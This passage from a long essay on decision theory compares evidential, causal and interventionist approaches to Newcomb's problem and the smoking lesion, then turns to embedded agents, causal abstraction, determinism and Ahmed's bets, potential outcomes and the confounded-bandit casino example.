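Stern concludes that neither side is right about all decisions. Moriah should regard her decision as an intervention, but an agent facing a predictor who could not possibly be wrong should not. If that agent's decision could depart from the earlier state that the predictor examined, the predictor could be wrong.

Even if a predictor is fallible, the agent's decision may not be an intervention. In one case in Stern's dissertation, the predictor is right 95% of the time and errs only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily. The agent has no control over the air pressure, so she should still be certain that she isn't intervening. If she doesn't know what causes the errors, she may reasonably be unsure whether she is intervening.

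Stern rejects a simple rule for handling the uncertainty, which is to calculate expected utility once by intervening on the act and once by conditioning on it, then average the results according to how confident the agent is that she is intervening. Suppose Moriah suspects that a weird obsession with Halloween caused her decision, and such an obsession also gets children ostracised at school. Then she has some reason to treat her decision as evidence that she will be ostracised, but none to treat it as evidence that she will be tired, because she knows that her iron level did not influence the decision. The averaging rule, however, gives weight to every correlation with yellowish skin, including the one with fatigue.

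Stern's generalised interventionist decision theory avoids this by evaluating the intention instead of the act:

U(x) = Σ_K P(K) × V(I = i_x, K).

Each K is a causal hypothesis, made up of a graph and the chances that go with it. I is the agent's intention, and i_x is the intention to do x. V is the value the agent expects if she forms that intention and K is true. Under some hypotheses the intention has no causes in the graph and is an intervention, while under others something in the graph influences it. Moriah can include a graph in which Halloween obsession influences her intention and leave out any graph in which iron deficiency does.

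Now consider a Newcomb agent who gives probability q to her decision being an intervention. If it is one, the box is full with probability p whatever she decides. If it isn't, the predictor is right with probability 0.99. Then

U(one box) = q × p × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $990,000
U(both boxes) = q × (p × $1,000,000 + $1,000) + (1 − q) × $11,000.

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves $979,000 − q × $980,000. She should take both boxes only if q is greater than 979/980, or about 99.9%. Stern gets nearly the same threshold, 899/900, for a predictor who is right 95% of the time. (He calculates it for the averaging rule, but the two rules agree in this simple graph.)

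It is hard to see how anyone could be that confident and still be facing Newcomb's problem. Stern imagines 100 agents, ten of whom have been given a free will that no predictor can foresee, though none of them knows it. The predictor is right about all of the other 90 and, by luck, about half of the ten, which makes 95%. An agent in this group should set q at 10%. If p is one half, her sums are

one box: 0.1 × $500,000 + 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $950,000
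both boxes: 0.1 × $501,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $51,000.

An EDT agent gets the same figures by conditioning on each act with a 95% predictor. If the predictor is still right about half of the agents who intervene, its overall accuracy at the threshold of 979/980 is 50.05%, which is also where an EDT agent switches. So in Newcomb's problem the generalised rule leads to the same choice as EDT, and it leads to CDT's choice only when the predictor is barely more accurate than chance.

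The rule has a less welcome result in the smoking lesion. With the numbers used earlier, smoking is better by 10 if the decision is an intervention and worse by 50 if the lesion influences it as it does for smokers generally, so the agent should smoke only if she is more than five-sixths sure that she is intervening. An agent like the one Sjölander describes, whose decision theory and beliefs are not influenced by the lesion, could be that sure, but other people might not be. Most philosophers think it is rational to smoke in either case, and Stern accepts that he disagrees with them. He finds it hard to see why someone whose genes may be influencing her decision should ignore the evidence it gives about her genes.

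### Robots and muscle twitches

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to treating decisions as interventions at all. His blog post *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions* begins with the question of where a fallible predictor's errors come from. Perhaps the agent's earlier state fully determines her choice, and the predictor has imperfect access to that state. Then the equation for her act has no error term, and no independent cause could set the act. If evaluating an option means conditioning on such a cause, she has no options to evaluate.

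One could answer that she has no free will in this case, and so no choice. Schwarz replies that few people think robots have uncaused freedom, and yet robots face decisions. Many people are interested in decision theory because they want to program them. (Whether determinism leaves room for choice at all depends partly on how one picks out the agent's act from its physical surroundings.)

A robot's action can have causes and still be independent in the way an intervention is. *Measure-Theoretic Causality* compares a robot talking to a friend to a game in which each player has private information. The robot can't base its actions on what only the friend knows, and this produces essentially the same independences as an intervention. This explains well why robots can usually treat their choices as interventions. In Newcomb's problem, however, the predictor's private information is about the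 robot. Even if the robot can't see the prediction, its action and the prediction depend on the same earlier state.

Schwarz's second objection supposes that the act does have an error term. The agent's disposition usually determines which boxes she takes, but occasionally a random electromagnetic fluctuation in her muscles determines this instead. The fluctuation meets all four of Woodward's conditions for an intervention: it causes the act, overrides the disposition, affects her winnings only through what she takes, and is independent of what is in the box. Her deliberation does not meet all four. If she conditions on an intervention to take one box, she is asking how well things go when a fluctuation makes her arm jerk towards one box. She has no control over the fluctuation, and it doesn't even respond to what she believes or wants.

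There is also a purely probabilistic problem, which Schwarz credits to Stern. Suppose an agent is considering whether to smoke, and her decision really is an independent intervention. She gives equal credence to two hypotheses about the chances. Under the first, the chance that she intervenes to smoke is 90%, and so is her chance of cancer. Under the second, both chances are 10%. In each, the two events are independent. If she intervenes to smoke, that is evidence for the first hypothesis, whose probability rises from 50% to 90%. Hence

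P(cancer | she intervenes to smoke) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82,

compared with 0.5 beforehand. She is certain that smoking has no effect on cancer, and conditioning on the intervention still counts against smoking.

As Stern explains, the causal Markov condition is plausible for objective chances but not for the beliefs of someone who is unsure what the chances are. The condition also doesn't help an agent who already has evidence about the effects of her choice, a case that Stern treats separately. The remedy is to weight each causal hypothesis by its unconditional probability, as Skyrms did and as Stern's formula does. The probability of cancer then stays at 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. So Glymour and Meek's single rule doesn't produce CDT's advice in every case unless one adds something like Stern's requirement of equal chances.

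Schwarz at first thought that the same remedy made interventions redundant. If the agent considers two hypotheses, that the box is full and that it is empty, and weights each by its unconditional probability, taking both boxes is better by $1,000 under either, even if she conditions on the ordinary act rather than on an intervention. He partly withdrew this in a later post, *IDT again*. If a hypothesis makes it certain that the box is full, he explains, the contents no longer vary with the prediction, although the graph has an arrow between them. Standard causal modelling rules out such idle arrows. That leaves a single model in which the contents do vary with the prediction. In that model the agent's decision can hardly be an error term, because she should be confident that the predictor foresaw it. Schwarz ended up more doubtful about using causal models in decision theory.

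### Interventions that nobody carries out

These objections assume that an intervention is an event that happens to the agent or that she brings about. But do(A=a) is only a change to a set of equations, and nothing in the world has to correspond to it. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, follows Hitchcock in making the related point that do(A=a) is not an event in the original probability space, so nobody can condition on it. Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, argues that one can still regard the resulting probabilities as conditional probabilities of a certain kind.

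Sjölander keeps the imagined intervention and the real act apart. In his framework a CDT agent's act has an ordinary equation of its own,

A := argmax_a E[U(a); m],

where m is the agent's model of its situation. The act therefore has causes, namely the model and the decision theory that the agent follows. The agent compares the potential outcomes U(a) to decide what to do, but nothing outside the system ever has to set the act, just as no meteor has to hit the moon in Pearl's example.

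This is the best reply to Schwarz's first two objections. A robot's fully determined act still has an equation, and we can replace that equation even though it has no error term. The reply also avoids the problem of muscle twitches, which arose because conditioning on an intervention meant looking for a real cause that fit the description, and a twitch was the only one available. Replacing the equation does not require the act to have any particular cause.

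The two-boxer can agree that her decision is not an intervention and that it is excellent evidence about the box. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) makes this concession explicitly. The prediction may depend probabilistically on the choice without depending on it causally, and CDT does not require the agent to condition on the choice. The paper cites David Lewis, who insisted in 1981 on defining expected utility with the agent's unconditional probabilities for what she cannot influence. Denying the correlation altogether would change the problem, since the predictor's skill defines it.

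However, the reply shows only that an agent can make the comparison, and she also needs a reason to be guided by it. Moriah has one because her decision meets Woodward's conditions, so the imagined intervention correctly forecasts what happens to people who decide as she does. The forecast is wrong in Newcomb's problem, where one-boxers get $990,000 on average and two-boxers get $11,000, because no single value of p gives both averages. The two-boxer has to argue separately that the agent should hold the prediction fixed, usually on the grounds that the money is already either there or not. That may be a good argument, but it is about how to choose, so EDT and CDT are again disagreeing about a principle. Not everyone who thinks causally accepts this argument. Spohn, in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, adds the causes of the agent's action to the model and defends one-boxing within CDT.

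### Leaving the computer alone

Vassend gives a more everyday argument for interventions, which doesn't need a predictor. Your computer usually works but sometimes freezes. There is no repair shop nearby and you know nothing about computers, so you can either try to fix it yourself or leave it alone. You should leave it alone, because doing nothing won't change how likely the computer is to work, and anything you try will make it less likely. You can see this without knowing the exact probabilities.

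Vassend shows that both reasons can't be true if one states them in conditional probabilities. Write E for the computer working well. The probability of E is an average over everything you might do:

P(E) = Σ_a P(a) × P(E | a).

The first reason becomes P(E | leave it) = P(E), and the second becomes P(E | a) < P(E) for every other act a. These can't both be true if you have some chance of interfering, because P(E) is the average of these conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely you are to choose each act. Suppose the computer works 90% of the time if you leave it alone and 60% of the time if you tinker, and you are equally likely to do either. Then P(E) is 75%, and leaving it alone appears to raise the probability to 90%.

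An interventionist's starting point is the computer running without interference, with a 90% chance of working, rather than an average over your acts. Tinkering is an intervention that lowers this chance to 60%. Leaving the computer alone is not an intervention and keeps the chance at 90%, so both reasons are true.

An EDT agent with these numbers also leaves the computer alone, so the example doesn't show that EDT leads to bad choices. Vassend objects that EDT can't reproduce the reasoning behind the choice. A defender could say that EDT only ranks acts by conditional probabilities, wherever those probabilities come from. Vassend answers that if they can come from any source, including causal reasoning, nothing distinguishes EDT from CDT. He also thinks a full theory of rational action should explain why an act is best. That seems fair, and the example supports using interventions in the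 kind of case they were designed for, where a person outside a system is deciding whether to interfere with it.

The owner can say how the computer behaves when left alone because she isn't part of it. A program running on the computer and deciding whether to change the computer's settings has no such baseline. Its deliberation uses the processor and memory, so it interferes with the machine even if it decides to do nothing.

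## Where is the action in a physical description of the agent?

A full physical description of that computer would give the state of every transistor and the rules by which one state leads to the next. It would include the program as a pattern in some of those transistors, but no variable would be labeled "the program's action". Soares and Fallenstein call CDT underspecified because it requires an agent to set a node that a sufficiently accurate model of the world does not contain. A neuron-by-neuron description of a person would also have no variable labeled as the person's action.

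One can usually pick out some transistors, such as those that drive the output port, and call their joint state the action. Soares and Fallenstein accept this, but expect it to become difficult where the line between agent and environment blurs, as when a program spreads itself over several machines. They cite a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm to try to evolve an oscillating circuit. The algorithm would have evolved one in a simulation, but on real hardware it turned the tracks of its motherboard into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. Anyone who had specified the algorithm's "output" beforehand would probably have counted the radio as part of the environment.

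### The agent that overheats

Even a boundary that is easy to draw can leave out something relevant. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that might overheat and whose actions require different amounts of computation. Can CDT account for the heat if its model omits the individual transistors?

Some invented figures help here. A program playing a game can make a safe move worth $5 or a clever move worth $10. Finding the clever move takes a long search, which heats the processor and has a 50% chance of destroying a $20 part. Let S be 1 if the program runs the search and 0 if not, let D be the damage, and let ε be 0 or 1 with equal probability:

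A := clever if S = 1, safe if S = 0
D := 20 × S × ε
U := 10 − D if A is clever, 5 − D if A is safe

An intervention on A leaves S alone, and therefore D as well. If s is the probability that the program runs the search,

E[U | do(A=clever)] = 10 − 10s
E[U | do(A=safe)] = 5 − 10s.

For any value of s, the clever move looks $5 better than playing safe. But programs that make the clever move average $10 − $10 = $0, while programs that play safe make $5.

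The graph has the same shape as the one for the smoking lesion, with the search in place of the lesion. But the search is part of how the program chooses its move, whereas smokers can't change their genes. If we intervene on S instead, we get $0 for searching and $5 for not searching, which is what actually happens to such programs.

Still, S is not always the right place to intervene. Before the search, the program should play safe. Once the search is over, it has already produced the heat, so the program should play the clever move it has found. A model with a single node for "the action" doesn't distinguish these two moments. Moving the intervention further back also has limits, since deciding whether to search takes some computation too. If the heat came only from carrying out the move, an arrow from the act to the heat would be enough. Soares and Fallenstein think graphical models can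 probably represent such problems, but they did not find it obvious how.

### One act, many physical states

If the program sometimes has the clever move stored in memory, the same output can come from a cool processor or a hot one. This is normal for any act described in ordinary terms. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) makes the general point that several detailed states typically realise one high-level state, so one high-level intervention may match many low-level ones. For the program, do(A=clever) then means do(clever from memory, or clever by search). The first pays $10 and the second $0 on average, while the safe move pays $5. So whether the clever move is better than the safe one depends on whether it comes from memory or search, which the label "clever" doesn't specify.

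Epidemiologists have argued about a similar case. Pearl's *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* discusses Hernán and Taubman's claim that the effect of obesity on mortality is undefined, because the chance of dying depends on whether people change their weight through diet or exercise.

Pearl (2017), in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, explains why his definition excludes "or" from interventions. After an equation is replaced, every variable must still have a unique value, and "X is x₂ or x₃" doesn't give X one. To evaluate it, we would have to specify how often each value would occur after the intervention, and the original probabilities may contain no information about that.

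Philosophers have a method that does give an answer. Take a "world" to be one complete assignment of values to the variables. When we condition on A, the worlds where A is false give up their probability, and all the remaining worlds share it in proportion to what they had. In imaging, which comes from David Lewis, each excluded world w′ passes its probability only to S_A(w′), the set of A-worlds most similar to it:

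P(w after imaging on A) = Σ_w′ P(w′) × P(w | S_A(w′)).

Pearl shows that imaging gives the same result as do(X=x) if worlds with the same past count as equally similar and share what they receive in proportion to their earlier probabilities. Unlike do(X=x), imaging also works for "or". If Z stands for everything that X doesn't affect,

P(y | do(x₂ or x₃)) = Σ_z P(z) × P(y | z, x₂ or x₃).

This amounts to a policy of looking at Z and then choosing between x₂ and x₃ with their existing relative odds at that value of Z.

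In Pearl's example, diners complain after a bad meal that they should have asked the taxi driver to take them to either of the other two restaurants. Without instructions, drivers take 80% of customers to restaurant 1, 10% to restaurant 2 and 10% to restaurant 3. If that is all we know, imaging gives each of the alternatives a 50% chance. But the percentages would be the same if one driver in ten were paid by restaurant 3 to take everybody there, while the others chose restaurant 1 eight times out of nine and restaurant 2 otherwise. In that case, if restaurant 1 were ruled out, the other drivers would all go to restaurant 2, giving it a 90% chance.

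The same numbers fit the program. In new positions, one in ten, it always searches and plays the clever move. In familiar positions it plays safe eight times out of nine and otherwise recalls the clever move from memory. An agent that knows only the overall percentages would value the clever move at

0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × $0 = $5,

the same as the safe move. An agent that also knows about the two kinds of position would value it at

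0.9 × $10 + 0.1 × $0 = $9.

Pearl ends with an unresolved argument between two theorists. A defender of imaging sees nothing wrong with an answer that changes when the agent learns more about the mechanism. A structural theorist replies that unless we know how each driver reacts to having fewer choices, we can only give an interval, from the effect of one option to the effect of the other. For the program, that interval is $0 to $10, which doesn't settle whether to play the clever move. The structural theorist's caution seems right for an embedded agent, because the agent's own hardware plays the taxi driver's role, and the percentages are based on how that hardware behaved while the agent was choosing in its old way.

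### When a high-level intervention is well defined

Researchers who study causal abstraction ask when a simple causal model faithfully summarises a detailed one. They usually require the two models to give matching results under interventions. *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (2025) explains that intervening in the detailed model and then summarising should give the same result as summarising first and then making the matching intervention in the simple model.

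*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) discusses the abstract invariance condition, which makes this possible. Two detailed states may count as the same high-level state only if they have the same downstream effects. Total cholesterol violates this condition because it adds together HDL, which lowers the rate of heart disease, and LDL, which raises it.

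So an action variable is good enough if every physical way of performing the act has the same consequences for whatever the agent cares about. Taking the $10 bill passes this test because the payoff doesn't depend on which muscle fibres contract. The clever move fails, though we could fix this by treating "clever from memory" and "clever by search" as separate acts. We can't keep dividing acts indefinitely, because nobody decides between patterns of transistors, and an option that the agent cannot choose is no use to it. Variables that nearly pass the test may be tolerable, and *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* uses a measure of how far a high-level model departs from the detailed one under a given intervention.

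Xia and Bareinboim also show how to carry on when the condition fails. In their example, two cheap insurance plans lead to approved claims with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and an analyst lumps them together as "cheap". One company sells the good cheap plan four times as often as the bad one, and another company does the reverse. The analyst can treat do(cheap) as a lottery over the two plans, weighted by how often each company sells them. A cheap plan from the first company then has an approval rate of

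0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74,

and one from the second company has a rate of 0.26.

In the detailed model, the company influences approval only through the plan. In the summary, it needs its own arrow to approval, because it still affects which cheap plan the customer gets. Intervening on a coarse description of an act therefore may not cut the act off from its causes. Even after we fix what the agent does, the factors that shape how it acts continue to influence the result.

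Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) point out in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* that to apply a causal model to the physical world, somebody also has to say which actions count as which interventions. They illustrate this with a dialogue. Sofia is sure that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A changes too. Sofia tells him that he must have intervened on A as well, and should try again. She accepts an action as the right intervention only when the result agrees with her prediction, so no result could prove her wrong. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that any interpretation of actions as interventions is circular in this way if it has four properties they consider desirable. Under such an interpretation, every causal model that fits the passive observations counts as correct.

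The overheating program could make the same excuse as Sofia. When the part burns out, it could conclude that it had set both A to "clever" and the heat, and keep its faulty graph. To learn anything from the accident, it has to decide beforehand which physical events count as making the move. Jørgensen and colleagues describe interpretations that avoid this circularity, but the choice among them is an extra assumption that the causal model does not supply.

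### Determinism and small miracles

Suppose the agent has found an action variable that passes the test. If the laws of nature are deterministic, the complete state of the world long ago fixes every later state, including the states of the transistors that make up the act. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, sets out the resulting puzzle as four claims about someone who chooses a:

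1. If you hadn't chosen a, no law of nature would have been broken.
2. If you hadn't chosen a, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.
3. If you hadn't chosen a, something would have been different.
4. If two things would have been true, then anything that necessarily follows from them together would have been true as well.

Each claim is plausible, but they cannot all be true. Unbroken laws and the same initial conditions together entail everything that actually happens, so claims 1, 2 and 4 imply that nothing would have been different. An agent cannot resolve the conflict by giving up claim 3, because it would then have nothing to compare.

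Lewis gives up claim 1. In his view, the closest world in which you act differently matches ours until shortly before the act. A small miracle then occurs, a local violation of our laws just big enough to produce the act, and afterwards the laws hold again. Arif Ahmed illustrates this in *Causal Decision Theory is false* with Richard Nixon and the button on his washing machine. If Nixon doesn't press it, the closest world where he does might be one where a single neuron fires that didn't fire in ours.

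Cian Dorr gives up claim 2 instead. He keeps the laws and lets the past differ microscopically at every earlier time, while large-scale history stays much the same. In *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, McNamara repeats Dorr's objection to miracles. In the example, Frank has spent his career defending a law that is true and deterministic. On Lewis's account, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, the law would have had an exception, and Frank would have devoted his whole career to a mistake.

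### Betting on the laws and the past

Which account is right doesn't matter for most decisions, but it does for some bets Ahmed designed. In Gallow's version of one of them, you are certain that the laws are deterministic and that no miracle ever breaks them. Bet a pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is one. Bet b pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is. You should obviously take a.

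On Lewis's account, CDT instead recommends b, because b looks better whichever bet you take. If you take a, you win $10, but if you had taken b, there would have been a miracle and you would have won $11. If you take b, you win $1, but if you had taken a, there would have been a miracle and you would have won nothing. Dorr's account leads to the same trouble if we replace "there is no miracle" with a full description of the initial conditions, of which you are also certain.

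Gallow's solution uses structural equations and gives up claim 4. In it, a counterfactual is true if it holds in some correct causal model. One correct model contains your bet, whether there is a miracle, and your winnings. Your bet has no influence on whether there is a miracle, so changing the bet leaves the laws unbroken. Another contains your bet, the initial conditions, and your winnings, and the initial conditions stay fixed when the bet changes. CDT therefore recommends a in both cases.

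But no correct model may contain the bet, the miracle and the initial conditions together. Gallow requires the variables in a model to be distinct, which means at least that every combination of their values must be possible, but a different bet is impossible given unbroken laws and the actual initial conditions. The requirement also has independent support. If a die lands on five, and we treat "high" and "odd" as separate variables, we have to say either that it would still have been odd if it hadn't landed high, or that it would still have been high if it hadn't landed odd. Neither seems true. So Gallow's theory holds the laws fixed and holds the past fixed, but doesn't settle whether both would have stayed the same.

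Schwarz describes the underlying difficulty in *Decision-making under determinism*. You control neither the past nor the laws, yet together they logically determine what you will do, which is supposed to be within your control.

Ahmed's own bet on the past is harder to deal with. Suzie believes in determinism. Let P be the proposition that the state of the world ten million years ago, together with the actual laws, determines that she now takes Bet 2. She has to choose one of these:

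| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | $1 | −$10 |

Nothing she does now can affect the distant past, and Bet 1 pays $9 more in either column, so CDT recommends Bet 1. But she can work out in advance that if she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1, while if she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1.

Gallow's semantics doesn't help Suzie. In the earlier bets you already knew the fact you were betting on, so holding that fact fixed was enough. Suzie doesn't know whether P is true, and holding P's truth value fixed is what makes Bet 1 look better.

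Some causal decision theorists accept the result. Elga, in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, observes that the argument for Bet 1 is the same as the argument for two-boxing, so anyone who likes one is under some pressure to accept the other. Ahmed reports that everyone he tried the case on, "in philosophy seminars and in pubs", preferred Bet 2. This included the causal decision theorists, who insisted that their theory must agree. McNamara tries to make causal decision theory favor Bet 2 by letting context settle what stays fixed. In a bet about a law, for example, the relevant alternatives are ones in which that law keeps its truth value. Williamson and Sandgren, in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, propose using impossible worlds or changing how the decision problem refers to the laws.

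Denying that Suzie is free under determinism would not be enough, because Ahmed has a version of the case with chancy laws. Suppose a fact Q about the distant past is 20% likely given that she takes the first of two bets and 80% likely given that she takes the second. The first pays $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if not. The second pays $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if not. The first is better by $2 whether or not Q is true, but people who take it lose 20 cents on average, while people who take the second win 20 cents on average.

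### What surgery leaves open

Replacing the equation for A doesn't resolve the dilemma about laws and the past, although the dilemma doesn't arise in an ordinary causal model. The model for the $5 and $10 bills, for example, has no variables for the laws or the initial conditions of the universe, so do(A=10) doesn't specify whether the different act comes from a miracle or a different past. In a complete physical model, the equations are the laws, so deleting one breaks a law. Pearl accepts this comparison with a miracle and notes that Lewis called such minimal surgery a "little miracle".

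Causal abstraction provides a test for when a model can leave out how an act came about. The same act could have come about through a miracle or a slightly different past. If both lead to the same payoff, as they do in nearly every decision people make, do(A=a) has a definite value and the agent need not choose between them. A bet on a miracle fails the test because its payoff depends on which of the two occurred, so the modeller has to add an assumption about what stays fixed.

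Suzie's problem would remain even under that assumption. In the causal graph for her bet, the distant past influences both her act and her payoff, just as the agent's predisposition does in Newcomb's problem. Intervening on her act holds the past fixed, so comparing her options this way favors the bet that she knows will lose. The problem needs no predictor, because the state of the world ten million years ago is as reliable a guide to her act as an infallible forecast.

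## What do potential outcomes say when the agent's choice has been predicted?

Suzie knows that whoever takes Bet 1 loses. She could not use this when comparing interventions, because E[U | do(A=a)] is an average over all agents, whatever they would have chosen for themselves. Potential outcomes let us split that average by the act agents actually choose. E[U(a) | A=a′] is the average utility that agents who actually choose a′ would get under act a. In Newcomb's problem, we can calculate this separately for one-boxers and two-boxers to find out whether the rich one-boxers would have been even richer with both boxes.

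### Rubin's assumptions

Rubin's framework needs four assumptions before data can tell us anything about potential outcomes. Suppose researchers are testing a headache pill.

Consistency means that people who take the pill get their potential outcome for taking it. In symbols, if A=a then U=U(a). No interference means that one person's result doesn't depend on who else takes the pill. A vaccine would violate this condition. The treatment must also have no hidden versions. As *Extending the sufficient component cause model* explains, an exposure should have the same effect on a person however they came to be exposed. Rubin calls the conditions on interference and versions together the "stable unit treatment value assumption".

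The fourth assumption concerns the assignment mechanism, which is whatever determines who takes the pill. It is ignorable if knowing who took the pill reveals nothing about people's potential outcomes beyond what the researchers have already measured:

(U(0), U(1)) ⊥ A | Z.

Here ⊥ means "is independent of", and Z stands for the measurements. Assigning each patient's treatment by coin toss guarantees this independence. But *Estimating causal effects of internet interventions in the context of nonadherence* warns that when people choose their own treatment, their motivation may affect both what they choose and how well they do.

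Newcomb's problem meets the first three assumptions. A one-boxer's actual winnings equal her potential outcome under one-boxing. The predictor fills each agent's box based only on a forecast of that agent, though identical agents raise a separate problem. And the payoff depends only on which boxes she takes and what is in them, not on whether she takes them eagerly or reluctantly. The overheating program's "clever move" would have violated this third assumption, because one version of it took little computation and another took a lot.

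Ignorability fails in Newcomb's problem for the same reason that an agent's decision failed Woodward's fourth condition. The assignment mechanism is the agent's deliberation, and the predictor has already forecast which choice it will produce.

### One-boxers with both boxes

Suppose again that the predictor is right about 99% of the agents in each group. Then 99% of one-boxers have a full box. One-boxers get $990,000 on average, and would have got $991,000 by taking both boxes. Only 1% of two-boxers have a full box. Two-boxers get $11,000 on average, and would have got $10,000 by taking one box.

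| | U(one box) | U(both boxes) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents who take one box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Agents who take both boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in each row, yet the agents in the upper row are far richer. The groups' actual winnings differ by $990,000 − $11,000 = $979,000, which we can split into

the effect of taking one box instead of both: $990,000 − $991,000 = −$1,000
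the gap there would be if everyone took both: $991,000 − $11,000 = $980,000.

Statisticians would call the $980,000 selection bias. It comes from the kind of people who take one box, not from any effect of taking one box. On this reading, one-boxers already had a million dollars waiting for them and gave up another thousand.

This states the case for two-boxing clearly, but it relies on the figures of $991,000 and $10,000, which nobody observes. We got them by assuming that the contents of the box would have been the same if the agent had chosen differently, and a one-boxer may reject that assumption. *Contingent Free Choice* (2019) describes the disagreement in terms of possible worlds. For the one-boxer, in the closest world where she takes both boxes, the predictor foresaw this and left the opaque box empty. For the two-boxer, in the closest world where he takes one box, the predictor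 was wrong about him, so the box is still empty. Which of them is right depends on an assumption about how to order the worlds.

If we fill in the table the one-boxer's way, assuming the predictor is as accurate as usual about the choice the agent didn't make, both rows show $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. The amounts people actually receive are the same as before, so any record of choices and winnings, however long, fits both tables equally well. The one-boxer's table also restores ignorability for averages, because its two rows are identical.

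An experiment could produce the missing figures. After the predictor has filled the box, an official tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he makes the agent do the opposite of what she was about to do. If the predictor was forecasting what agents were about to do, would-be one-boxers who are made to take both boxes will average $991,000. A one-boxer can accept this result and still deny that it bears on her choice, since nobody is going to overrule her. She wants to know how much she would have if she herself decided to take both.

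### Natural and imposed choices

For each agent, the official's experiment involves the choice she was about to make and the choice the official imposes. Ordinary notation doesn't distinguish these choices, but Dawid (2021), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, uses one variable for the treatment that somebody intends a person to have and another for the treatment the person gets. The two treatments are the same if nobody intervenes.

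Dawid's example is someone with a headache deciding whether to take aspirin. She has data on other people, but evening headaches last longer than morning ones, and people may have taken aspirin mostly for evening headaches. If so, intending to take aspirin is a sign of a long headache, whether or not the person takes it. With separate variables for the intended and actual treatment, one can ask how long a headache would last if somebody stopped a person who was about to take aspirin. Ignorability then means that the intended treatment is irrelevant to the result once we fix the treatment a person gets. Dawid points out that this can't be tested with ordinary data, because everybody gets the treatment intended for them.

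Dawid applies the distinction only to the people in the data. He writes that the decision-maker's own intention "need not be defined", and that her decision has no probability distribution because it is up to her. This is reasonable for a person deciding how to treat a headache, but in Newcomb's problem someone has already forecast the decision.

The decision-maker still has to judge which people in the data she resembles, and Dawid's framework lets us state the dispute between EDT and CDT in terms of that judgment. She might judge that she would be like the one-boxers if she took one box and like the two-boxers if she took both. Dawid calls this post-treatment exchangeability, and it gives her an expected $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. Alternatively, she could compare herself with everyone before anybody acts, and judge that if all of them, including her, had to take the same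 boxes, she could expect the same payoff as anyone else. This is pre-treatment exchangeability, and if half of the agents are one-boxers, it gives her an expected $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both.

Dawid argues that when intentions carry information about results, an agent can't assume she is comparable to the people who took each treatment, because the two groups differ and she can't be like both. That is right for the person with a headache, whose headache is already a morning or an evening one. A one-boxer would reply that the agent only has to be like the group she is about to join.

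Dawid ultimately aims to remove the intention variables after using them. Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, reply that a causal theory needs to keep them. In their example, a study finds that a manufacturer's customers have lower cholesterol than other people. The manufacturer hires a firm to confirm this in a randomised trial, and the firm, keen to be hired again, adjusts the measuring software until the trial's results match the study's. The results agree, as they would if the assignment were ignorable, but only because the firm rigged them. Without a variable for what people would have chosen, the theory cannot distinguish this case from one in which the results agree without rigging.

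Their own device is the single-world intervention graph. To draw one, split the node for the act in two. One half is the agent's natural choice, A, and keeps all the arrows that pointed into the node. The other half is the imposed value, a, and takes all the arrows that led out of it. For Newcomb's problem this gives

disposition → A
a → U(a)
disposition → prediction → U(a).

A path still runs from A back to the disposition and then through the prediction to U(a), so the natural choice is evidence about the potential outcome but does not influence it. The table of four values summarises this relationship. Pearl's do-operator does not represent this relationship, because it deletes the equation that would have produced A. Richardson and Robins instead imagine observing the natural choice and overriding it an instant later, before it has any effects.

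That last condition limits which predictors the graph can represent. Suppose the predictor reads the agent's intention in her face and fills the box just before she moves. Her natural choice now has an effect that doesn't pass through what she ends up doing. Splitting the node would make the arrow to the prediction start from the imposed half, as if the predictor had foreseen the result of the official's coin toss. To avoid this, the modeller would have to add the intention as a separate variable.

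### Using one's intention as evidence

If an agent's natural choice is evidence about potential outcomes, perhaps the agent should take that choice into account before acting. In *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2015), Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl propose a rule for this and illustrate it with a dishonest casino.

The casino has two slot machines and knows its customers. Which machine a gambler goes for depends on whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machine is blinking, though gamblers don't realise this. The machines can detect both and set their odds accordingly. The four combinations are equally common:

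| Gambler | Blinking? | Natural choice | Machine 1 pays | Machine 2 pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | No | Machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Yes | Machine 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk | No | Machine 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk | Yes | Machine 1 | 20% | 40% |

Gamblers who choose their own machine win 15% of the time on either one. The law requires a 30% win rate, so inspectors test the machines by assigning gamblers to them at random. Gamblers then win exactly 30% of the time on each machine, and the casino passes.

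Neither figure gives a gambler any reason to prefer one machine, since conditioning on the act yields 15% for both and intervening yields 30% for both. But a gambler who is about to play machine 1 can ask what each machine pays to people who are about to play machine 1. The general rule is to choose

argmax_a E[U(a) | A=a′],

where a′ is the agent's own intention. For gamblers drawn to machine 1, that machine pays (10% + 20%)/2 = 15%, and machine 2 pays (50% + 40%)/2 = 45%. The figures are reversed for those drawn to machine 2. Everyone should therefore do the opposite of what they feel like doing, and they will win three times as often.

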